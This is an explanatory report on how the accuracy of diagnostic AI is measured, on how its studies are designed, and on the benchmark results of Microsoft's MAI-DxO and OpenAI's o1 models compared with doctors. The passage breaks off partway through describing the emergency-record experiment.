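# AI diagnostic systems in clinical practice: accuracy, comparison with doctors, and use at scale

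## How diagnostic accuracy is measured, and what kinds of system exist

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's data to estimate which disease they may have. Radiologists use it to look for tumours on mammograms and clots on brain scans. Tuberculosis programmes use it to sort chest X-rays, and hospitals use it to monitor vital signs and identify patients who are getting worse. In the past few years, doctors and patients have also begun to describe symptoms to general-purpose chatbots and ask what could be wrong.

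The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of AI devices, with entries dating back to 1995. The list held about 1,450 devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues counted 1,059 radiology products among the 1,357 devices listed in December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Nearly all the listed devices came to market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to show that the product improves patient outcomes, so the evidence behind a diagnostic system usually consists of accuracy figures, which are easy to misread.

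### Two families of system

A specialised program does one task. Its developers collect a large set of past examples, such as chest X-rays, each labelled by an expert or a laboratory test, and adjust the program's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The finished program takes in one kind of data, which may be an image, a heart tracing, or a fixed set of measurements such as pulse, temperature and blood results. It produces a score for how strongly the data resemble those of people with the disease. The alert programs on hospital wards work the same way but recalculate the score as new measurements arrive.

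Developers train a large language model (LLM) differently, first to predict the next word in a sequence, using an enormous body of text, and then to answer questions. It can take any written input, such as a referral letter, a nurse's note or the patient's own account, and many current models also accept images. When asked for a diagnosis, it writes a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of possibilities with reasons.

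Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, call the specialised programs "deterministic" and the LLMs "probabilistic". With its parameters fixed, a specialised program always gives the same score for the same scan, whereas an LLM may word its answer or rank the diseases differently on a second run. They also argue that hospitals should leave images to the specialised programs. Their evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a test in which five LLMs of the 2025 generation interpreted a single head CT scan. One of the five mistook a stroke from a blocked vessel for a bleed, which shows that such an error is possible, but one scan can't give an error rate.

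The variable output of LLMs makes them difficult to regulate, though. In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI, the class of system that includes LLMs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices accept open-ended input and can change when another company updates the underlying model. One idea in the FDA's paper is to test them somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard examinations followed by confirmation on clinical cases. Until that summer the FDA's list was in effect a list of specialised programs. The Congressional Research Service knew of no authorised generative device on 10 June 2026, and on 25 June the company UpDoc announced clearance of what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing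 LLMs, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Researchers report the two separately because low sensitivity leaves sick people untreated, while low specificity sends healthy people for further tests.

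Overall accuracy can be high even when a program misses every case of a disease. If one person in 200 has the disease, a program that reports that nobody has it is right 99.5% of the time.

A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity alone do not determine it, because it also depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested. With a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 4% of flagged people have the disease if prevalence is 0.5%, and about 69% do if prevalence is 20%.

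| | 0.5% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 45 | 1,800 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 200 |
| People without the disease | 9,950 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 995 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 1,040 (4%) | 1,800 of 2,600 (69%) |

The general formula, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*, is

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

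The left column resembles a screening programme for the general public, and the right one a clinic whose patients already have symptoms. The test is the same in both. In screening, almost all the alarms come from healthy people because they far outnumber the sick, so specificity affects the predictive value far more than sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity would raise the predictive value only from 4% to 5%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to about 31%.

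A predictive value of 4% may be acceptable if the next step is a cheap laboratory test, but not if it is surgery. The negative results in the left column are very reassuring, since only 5 of the 8,960 people cleared had the disease.

### The operating threshold and the area under the curve

A specialised program produces a score, and somebody has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Lowering the threshold finds more disease but raises more false alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) treat the threshold for tuberculosis software as a decision for the health programme rather than a technical setting, because it determines how many confirming tests the programme must pay for. They report that World Health Organization guidance recommends that each programme set a target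 for sensitivity and then adjust the threshold using local data.

Choosing a threshold involves a judgement about harm, which arithmetic can make explicit. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between an extensive and a conservative operation. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a woman with cancer needed. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to nineteen, and a threshold of 40% up to three for every two needed. When the researchers' colleagues asked clinicians in different countries what thresholds were reasonable, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

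Sensitivity means very little without specificity, because a low enough threshold for a positive result can produce any sensitivity. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) therefore ask researchers to set in advance the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would make a test worth using, and to require the confidence intervals to lie entirely above these minimums. Their example is a study of rules for diagnosing bacterial throat infection in children, which set both minimums at 85%. One rule's estimates met both, but the investigators rejected it because its confidence intervals extended below 85%. This practice is unusual, and in a sample of 126 published accuracy studies, only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims.

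To summarise performance across all thresholds, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer.

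The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though surgeons would then advise the women at highest risk against extensive surgery. They conclude that no AUC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful. A model also needs calibration, meaning, for example, that about 30% of patients with a stated risk of 30% turn out to have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which subtracts the false positives from the true positives, weighting each false positive by the harm implied in the threshold. At ADNEX's 10% threshold, nine false positives cancel one true positive.

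### Scoring a ranked list

An LLM's list of diagnoses has no score on which to set a threshold, so researchers usually report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* entries. A correct diagnosis in third place counts towards top-5 accuracy but not top-1. A longer list can raise this figure but never lower it, so a comparison between an LLM and a doctor is fair only if both may name the same number of diseases. Graders also have to decide what counts as a match. If the patient had a particular subtype of lymphoma and the entry is "lymphoma", one grader may accept it and another may not.

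Top-k accuracy is not comparable with sensitivity. Test sets for LLMs generally consist of people who all had some illness, so the measure does not penalize a system for suggesting a frightening disease to a healthy person. It also leaves out the cost of the tests a doctor might order to check the other diagnoses on the list.

### The reference standard

All these measures depend on knowing which patients have the disease. Researchers determine this with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the true diagnosis. It may be a biopsy, a laboratory culture, a period of follow-up or, where nothing better exists, the agreement of several experts.

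Accuracy estimates become unreliable when the confirming test is invasive and doctors order it mainly for people the system has already flagged. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical cancer-screening example with 500 people. Imaging is abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have the disease. If only the people with biopsies are counted, imaging caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 people without the disease, a specificity of 58%.

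Both figures are wrong. A rough correction assumes that, within each image group, disease is as common among people without a biopsy as among those with one. There would then be about 67 cases among people with abnormal images and about 50 among those with normal images, which lowers sensitivity to about 57% and raises specificity to about 91%. But this correction depends on only five patients. If the 40 biopsies had found three cases, the corrected sensitivity would be 69%, and if they had found eight, it would be 45%. The warning in the paper's title applies when, as here, there are few false negatives.

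This is verification bias, and it is common in studies of AI. It was the most frequent source of bias among the thyroid-nodule studies in *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, because pathologists generally had tissue only from nodules that surgeons had removed. A related problem arises when different patients get different reference standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of these, 57 had the definitive X-ray of the arteries, and for the other 74 the investigators relied on the absence of any later sign of an embolism. Screening programmes also rely on follow-up. A cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screen that did not detect it, is called an interval cancer. Counting these gives a rough idea of what the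 readers missed, though some of the tumours will have grown since the screen.

### Testing on new patients

A system nearly always does well on data like those its developers used. Internal validation tests it on patients from the same population whose data the developers held back. External validation tests the finished system on patients from places or periods the developers did not use, and measured accuracy often falls. Toma and Yusupov cite a review of radiology programs in which most lost at least some accuracy on outside data.

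When a system's accuracy changes from one setting to another, the usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data the system was built on and the data it meets in use. The shift may come from different patients, different equipment or a software update. Nguyen and colleagues note that people with earlier tuberculosis or chronic lung disease can trigger false positives, and that developers' own collections tend to contain too many obvious cases. Sometimes the system has learned the wrong features. Toma and Yusupov describe pneumonia detectors that had learned features peculiar to one hospital instead of signs of the disease. Accuracy depends on where a test is used and is, as Korevaar and colleagues put it, "not a fixed property" of the test.

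Testing LLMs on unseen cases is harder because their training text is so vast, and developers disclose so little of it, that an outside researcher often cannot tell whether it included a published case. Recent or unpublished cases are the best available substitute for data from a new hospital.

### What each kind of study can establish

*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out multi-step medical tasks, sorts studies into five levels by how close they are to routine care. It warns that a higher level does not by itself show that a system works. The order below is similar, and the same warning applies.

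Vignettes are written descriptions of patients. They are cheap to produce, and doctors and machines can be tested on the same cases. They can test whether a system reaches the right diagnosis from a given set of facts. But the writer has already selected the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Writers also favour unusual cases, so a score on vignettes is weak evidence of performance in routine practice.

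Past patient records include the missing values, abbreviations and irrelevant complaints found in real practice. If researchers include every patient in order, the records also reflect the true mix of diseases. But they are still influenced by the doctors who made them. A record contains the tests that somebody thought worth ordering, so a system that reads it benefits from the doctors' suspicions. And because the patients' care is already over, researchers can't learn whether a better answer would have changed it.

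In a reader study, clinicians interpret stored cases, often with and without the software. This design can test whether the software performs better than clinicians and, separately, whether clinicians perform better with the software than without it. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* lists requirements for either comparison, including the same cases for both sides or random allocation, and blinding of one reading to the other. The design's weakness is its artificial setting. Readers know they are being tested, the cases usually include far more disease than a normal day's work, and mistakes do not harm patients.

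In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, a hospital runs a frozen version of the system on patients as they arrive but hides the results from staff, so they don't affect care. According to *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for pathology laboratories, such trials can expose failures that tests on stored data miss, because every step has to work under live conditions. A recent review found 75 silent trials across 16 countries. These trials cannot show what clinicians would do with the results, because clinicians never see them.

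Only a randomised trial deals with that, because it assigns patients, clinicians or whole clinics by chance to care with or without the system and compares the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every claim about an effect state the population, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect on a human outcome, the alternative and the period. The choice of outcome matters as much as the randomisation. A trial that randomises doctors and then grades them on vignettes gives firm evidence about their performance on vignettes, but not about whether patients benefit. To learn that, investigators have to count deaths, complications, late-stage disease or other outcomes that patients would notice.

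Trials of that last kind are scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-authorised devices to a registered trial. The main outcome was accuracy or another stand-in measure in 28 of the 34, and something patients would feel in 3. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found trials only through links in the FDA's summaries, which may omit some. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 registered AI studies of all kinds, almost none of them on generative or semi-autonomous systems.

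Many randomised trials of diagnostic AI aim to show that it saves labour without making care worse, for instance when software takes over part of double reading, in which two specialists independently read each mammogram. Such a non-inferiority trial needs a margin, the largest loss that the investigators would accept, which they fix before they see results. Suppose that ordinary reading finds 80% of cancers, the AI group finds 79%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +2 points, the trial succeeds, because even the worst plausible loss is smaller than 5 points. If the interval runs from −7 to +5, the trial fails, because a loss larger than 5 points remains plausible.

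In a non-inferiority trial, a wide margin makes it easier for the new method to pass, and even a margin that looks small can be wide. Where screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a margin of 1 per 1,000 would let a new method pass while finding one-sixth fewer cancers. A carelessly run trial also makes passing easier, because the two groups look alike when clinicians ignore the software.

### Second opinion, triage and autonomous use

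How a system should be compared with doctors depends on its job. When it offers a second opinion, a clinician also examines the case and makes the final decision, so the relevant comparison is between the same clinicians' performance with and without it. The system's own accuracy is not enough to predict this, because doctors may dismiss good advice or, through automation bias, accept bad advice over their own better judgement. In the US, software that advises professionals can fall outside FDA regulation if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

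Triage covers two arrangements with very different risks. In the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage software for radiology flags urgent scans and gives no other finding. It removes no case from the reading queue, according to FDA text that Innolitics reproduces, so if the software misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan at the usual time. The fair test compares how soon patients get treatment with and without the software, including those whose scans are read later because urgent cases moved ahead.

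In tuberculosis screening, by contrast, triage decides whether a person gets the confirming test, and someone below the threshold may go home, so missed cases matter much more. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity, which would be useful because it spares 30% of healthy people further testing and misses one sick person in a thousand.

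An AI system is used autonomously when someone acts on its result without a clinician first reading the case. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to billing codes for AI, uses the word more loosely. At the lowest of its three "autonomous" levels, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must still accept or reject. At the middle level, the physician can stop an action before it happens, and at the highest, the software acts until a physician intervenes.

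Where there really is no such doctor, the system's own sensitivity and specificity matter directly. If the system replaces a specialist, the natural comparison is with that specialist. In a place that has no specialist, it should be compared with what patients would otherwise get, which may be no examination at all. A system somewhat less sensitive than an expert could still find a good deal of disease there that would otherwise go undetected.

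## Microsoft's MAI-DxO: step-by-step diagnosis in simulated cases

A vignette gives all the relevant facts at once, but real patients don't. A doctor hears a complaint, asks questions and orders tests, reconsidering along the way, until the answer seems certain enough to act on. Researchers call this sequential diagnosis and have written programs for it since the 1960s, at first for kidney disease and later for pathology and trauma. These programs used probability theory to update the list of likely diseases after each finding. They never spread widely, largely because experts had to supply the probabilities that link findings to diseases. An LLM learns many of those links from its training text.

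*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft AI, introduced SDBench, a test of sequential diagnosis, and MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), a system tested on it. The journal *Science* published a revised version on 22 October 2026. By 2025, LLMs already had near-perfect scores on multiple-choice medical exams, but these exams don't test whether a system can decide what to find out next. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, one of the researchers, told Reuters (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

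### How SDBench works

The original cases come from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) series in which doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital describe a puzzling patient and the eventual diagnosis. The researchers took 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 and turned each into an interactive exercise.

The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his chest images and a high proportion of red cells in his blood. The player can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

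A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full article, including the answer. It gives out a finding only when the player asks for it, and it doesn't interpret results or accept vague orders such as "blood work". Players often ask for information that the article doesn't contain. In early trials the Gatekeeper replied that such results were not available, but this showed players that they had diverged from what the real doctors did. The researchers therefore had it invent realistic results consistent with the rest of the case, without telling players that they were invented.

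A second model, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong; treatment would hardly change |
| 3 | The right general category, but with an error that would change the tests or the outlook |
| 2 | Only superficial similarity |
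| 1 | Completely wrong, and likely to lead to harmful care |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. Graders judge near-matches, such as "lymphoma" for a particular subtype, by whether the difference would affect the patient's care. In the 2025 study the Judge was OpenAI's o3, the same model that powered the best-scoring version of MAI-DxO, so it might have favoured answers in its own style. Microsoft's doctors checked 112 of its verdicts, half on the system's answers and half on those of human doctors. They disagreed with five, and in four of those they thought the Judge had been too strict. The check was small and done in-house, but it showed no sign of favouritism.

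SDBench also adds up what the investigation would have cost. Each round of questions counts as a $300 doctor's visit. Software matches each test ordered to a billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 list. A language model estimates the price of the fewer than 2% of tests without a match.

If tests were free, a system could reach the right diagnosis by ordering all of them. Nori and colleagues also use cost as a rough measure of burdens that are harder to count, such as invasiveness and delay. An MRI scan and a biopsy may cost similar amounts, for example, but only the biopsy can cause bleeding. The total also leaves out the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis.

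### One model, five roles

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures that can run on almost any existing language model. It has one model play a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could prove it wrong. Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After the roles debate, the system asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

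The *Science* paper illustrates the difference this makes with a case of scurvy, retold in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 字母榜. The patient had been falling and had weak legs for months, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. Plain GPT-5 focused on nerve damage, including damage to the nerves that control automatic functions. It ordered a series of tests, then attributed the illness to a combination of factors and missed the scurvy.

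MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's past gastric bypass and a diet with very little fruit. Bypass surgery can reduce nutrient absorption, and a severe lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. The system ordered a blood test for vitamin C, which confirmed the diagnosis.

Nerve damage could explain the falls and the weakness, but not the gum symptoms. According to 字母榜, the researchers reviewed cases and found that plain GPT-5 and o3 sometimes kept their first idea even when later findings pointed to a different one. The Challenger role is meant to prevent this.

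One case in the 2025 preprint illustrates the cost role. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it. The total cost was $795.

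### The 2025 results

To compare the system with doctors, the researchers recruited 21 in the US and the UK, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors used a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper and had no time limit. The researchers told them not to use search engines, AI tools or other online sources, because the NEJM cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers.

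The doctors worked on only the 56 most recent cases and gave 764 diagnoses. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and were right 19.9% of the time, with the best doctor reaching 41%. The most expensive version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5% on all 304 cases. In that version, several panels work separately and another panel chooses among their answers.

The 85.5% and the 20% therefore come from different sets of cases, but this hardly affects the comparison, because MAI-DxO running on o3 scored 83.9% on the doctors' 56 cases. The system could also send several requests at once, while the doctors sent theirs one at a time, but its accuracy did not change when the researchers restricted it to one at a time.

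| | Correct on NEJM cases | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | |
| Doctors without references (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| **2026** | | |
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
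| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the lead over the doctors came from the underlying model. With no budget limit, the panel solved about 10 more of the 304 cases than o3 did alone, which was not a statistically significant difference. But it cut the cost by 40%. For a strong model, the panel's main benefit was similar accuracy with less testing. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points.

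### The 2026 results

The main changes in the *Science* paper were that some doctors could now consult references and that the comparison included a new set of ordinary emergency cases. On the NEJM cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives scores of 83% for MAI-DxO, 22% for doctors without references and 36% for doctors with textbooks and the internet. On the emergency cases, which numbered 325 according to 字母榜, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

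Again, the model contributed more than the panel. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the NEJM cases, and the panel added 4.3 percentage points, or about 13 cases. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger base models, with the panel adding to it. Results improved when the researchers repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and left the panel's method unchanged.

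Microsoft AI also states that the system gets these results at a half or a third of the cost, but on the NEJM cases that depends on the version. Without a budget, MAI-DxO's diagnoses cost $5,430 per case, about $700 more than those of the doctors with references. With a budget, they cost $2,241, less than half the doctors' figure, and were right 80.9% of the time. This is a strong result because the budgeted version beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost. The costs are estimates based on American prices and simulated tests, and no hospital has yet saved money by using the system.

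### Generalists and specialist cases

A family doctor would usually refer a patient like those in the NEJM cases to a specialist. In the study, generalists instead had to finish the investigation and make the final diagnosis alone. In hospitals, specialists or whole teams handle such cases, and the 2026 comparison still included no specialists, as IT之家 points out.

Nori and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025. They had recruited generalists because the cases range so widely across medicine, and they argued that no single doctor could be expected to master them all. They also asked whether such a system should fairly be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's account of the preprint, King and Nori go further and present the combination of breadth and depth as AI's advantage.

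Even so, the results don't show whether MAI-DxO would outperform the specialists who would otherwise see the patient. They do show that it far outperforms a generalist working alone on very hard cases, which matters for a remote clinic with nobody to refer to, a setting that Nori and colleagues mention. The 2026 study let doctors use references, which raised their score by 14 percentage points. This suggests that the 2025 design understated what doctors can do, although the system still scored more than twice as high.

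### Unusual cases and missing healthy patients

The NEJM chooses its cases for their difficulty and teaching value. Each has a definite answer, which its writers already knew when they chose which facts to include. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark built from emergency visits for chest pain, makes this criticism of case reports in general. In the scurvy case, for example, a single blood test confirms the diagnosis once a player connects the gums, the surgery and the diet. Everyday complaints such as tiredness or a sore back seldom have such a clear answer.

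The researchers wrote in 2025 that they did not know whether the gains would carry over to common conditions. They then tested the system on the 325 emergency cases, and its advantage did carry over, at least in simulation. These cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of anonymised emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and are much closer to generalists' work. The doctors' score rose from 36% to 47%, and the system's fell only slightly.

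The emergency cases have weaknesses too. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe them on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, as closer in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, so the text probably still contains some hindsight. Practising doctors also scored a surprisingly low 47% on typical cases, perhaps because they could not see or examine the patient. In another study, an OpenAI model given emergency patients' records had a much smaller lead over doctors, 67% to 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

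An emergency doctor's most important task is often to rule out a dangerous condition rather than to name the exact disease. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* points out that SDBench, like the other benchmarks the paper reviews, does not separately report missed diagnoses that needed urgent treatment. In an 80% score, a missed heart attack therefore counts the same as a missed case of shingles.

No patient in the NEJM set is healthy or has a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore could not measure false positives. The cost score discourages excessive testing, but only in people who are ill.

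The emergency set may have only partly solved this problem. Lapid describes its source as a database of emergency room admissions, and people whom doctors reassure and send home rarely have discharge summaries. Accuracy on such a set is therefore weak evidence of how often the system would recognise that nothing serious was wrong.

### Invented results and remembered answers

The researchers asked doctors to review 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, both real and invented, for hints and other inappropriate content. The reviewers flagged eight and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. This is reasonable evidence against leaks, but the reviewers could not check whether an invented result matched what the real patient's test would have shown, because no result had been reported for that test.

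In one transcript in the 2025 preprint, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. An invented blood result made MAI-DxO's first suspicion less likely, and the panel turned to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in tissues. The panel described the biopsy cells that would prove the disease and the leg bone changes that would support it. The Gatekeeper then reported both findings in almost the same words, and both are marked as invented in the transcript.

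The Gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis, so the results it invents tend to be clear and consistent with one another, whereas a real biopsy may miss the diseased tissue or come back inconclusive. Doctors received the same kind of results, which made the comparison fair in that respect, but clear results help most when someone orders the textbook test for a rare disease, and an LLM is likely to know that test. The 2026 version of SDBench still uses invented results, but Microsoft is releasing the code for the Gatekeeper, the Judge and the cost estimates, so other researchers can measure how much the invented results affect the scores.

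Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues accept that the journal's paywall does not rule this out. To address the concern, they kept the 56 newest cases hidden from the development team until the method was final. Most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 as on the older cases. The Erdheim-Chester transcript comes from a run on the day the journal published that case.

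This reply is convincing for the 2025 models but less so for the 2026 rerun, because newer models may have trained on text that includes the recent cases. The emergency set now provides the better evidence. Its records are much less likely to be in a model's training text, because researchers need training and a signed data agreement to obtain them, and MAI-DxO scored nearly as well on them as on the NEJM cases.

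### The planned hospital study

All of these results come from simulations. King and Nori wrote in 2025 that the system was not approved for clinical use and would first need safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. The next step is a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess, which will follow new patients as they arrive. According to Microsoft AI's announcement, patients will interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its performance with doctors' independent assessments. Lapid reports that the study will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. No results had appeared by late October 2026.

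The study will include people who turn out to have nothing serious, which the NEJM cases never did, and patients who describe their symptoms badly or leave things out. Much will depend on how the researchers decide which diagnosis is correct. If they treat the doctors' assessments as the truth, the system can at best agree with them. To show that it does better, they would have to follow patients for long enough to learn what was wrong. The emergency cases in SDBench also come from this hospital, so a good result there would not show how well the system performs elsewhere.

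## OpenAI's o1 against doctors on emergency department records

Before Microsoft announced its study at Beth Israel Deaconess, researchers there had tested an LLM on the records of real emergency patients. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series with doctors in six experiments. The o1 models are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Five experiments used written cases. The sixth used the hospital's records of 76 people at three points in their visit, and it received most of the press coverage when *Science* published the paper on 30 April 2026.

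### Five tests on written cases

For the written cases, the researchers compared the model with hundreds of clinicians who had worked through the same material in earlier studies. But graders marked the model's answers separately from the doctors', and the paper describes blinded grading only for the emergency records.

The first experiment tested o1-preview on 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series that Microsoft's SDBench also uses. The model was given the findings in each case, whereas in SDBench it has to ask for them. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7 to 84.8%), and its first choice was correct in 52%. On a subset of 101 cases, it was more accurate than doctors from an earlier study, both in its first choice and in its list of ten. To check whether the model had memorised answers, the researchers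 compared cases from before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few later cases to rule out a modest effect.

The researchers also asked o1-preview which tests to order next, and graders judged its plan correct in 87.5% of 136 cases. This scoring favours a model that orders too many tests. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one plan that got full marks for a patient whose kidneys were losing phosphate because of a tumour. The plan included the blood test and the scan that the real doctors used, but also coeliac serology, a genetic panel and a whole-body MRI. Peter Brodeur, the first author, told Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose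 physicians*, that the model tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do harm.

Three other experiments compared o1-preview with both doctors and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model:

| Cases | What graders scored | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, each in four stages | Write-ups with a perfect score for clinical reasoning | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | Fully trained: 28 of 80; in training: 16 of 72 |
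| 5 cases about what to do next | Median share of points | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| 6 diagnostic cases | Median share of points | 97% | 92% | 74% |

Scores on the teaching cases measured how well the reasoning was written out, which is easy for a fluent writer. The 46 doctors in the second row and the 25 in the third could use their normal reference sources. On the six diagnostic cases, which have never been publicly released, o1's estimated lead over the doctors was 20 percentage points. This was not quite statistically significant, with an interval from slightly below zero to 41.

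The fifth experiment tested estimates of the probability of a disease before and after a test result, comparing o1-preview with 553 practitioners, mostly doctors. In a breast cancer case, the true probability after a positive test was 3 to 9%. The practitioners' median estimate was 50%, a typical result of ignoring how rare a disease is, and o1-preview's was 2.8%. In a urinary infection case, the true probability after a positive test was at most about 8%, but the practitioners estimated 80% and o1-preview estimated 90%. Overall, o1-preview did only modestly better than GPT-4.

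### The emergency records

The researchers randomly picked 80 patients from a two-week period who had come to the emergency department and then been admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The hospital could not retrieve one record, which left 79 patients in the preprint, and the *Science* paper analyses 76.

For each patient they took text from the electronic record at three points:

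- At triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a doctor should see the patient, the record held age, sex, the main complaint, vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.
- At the end of the emergency visit, it held the doctor's history and examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning.
- On admission, it held the ward or intensive care team's own notes, with their assessment and plan.

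Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the full o1 (a successor to o1-preview), read the same unedited text as two attending physicians in internal medicine (fully qualified specialists). Each model and physician listed possible diagnoses, and only the top five counted.

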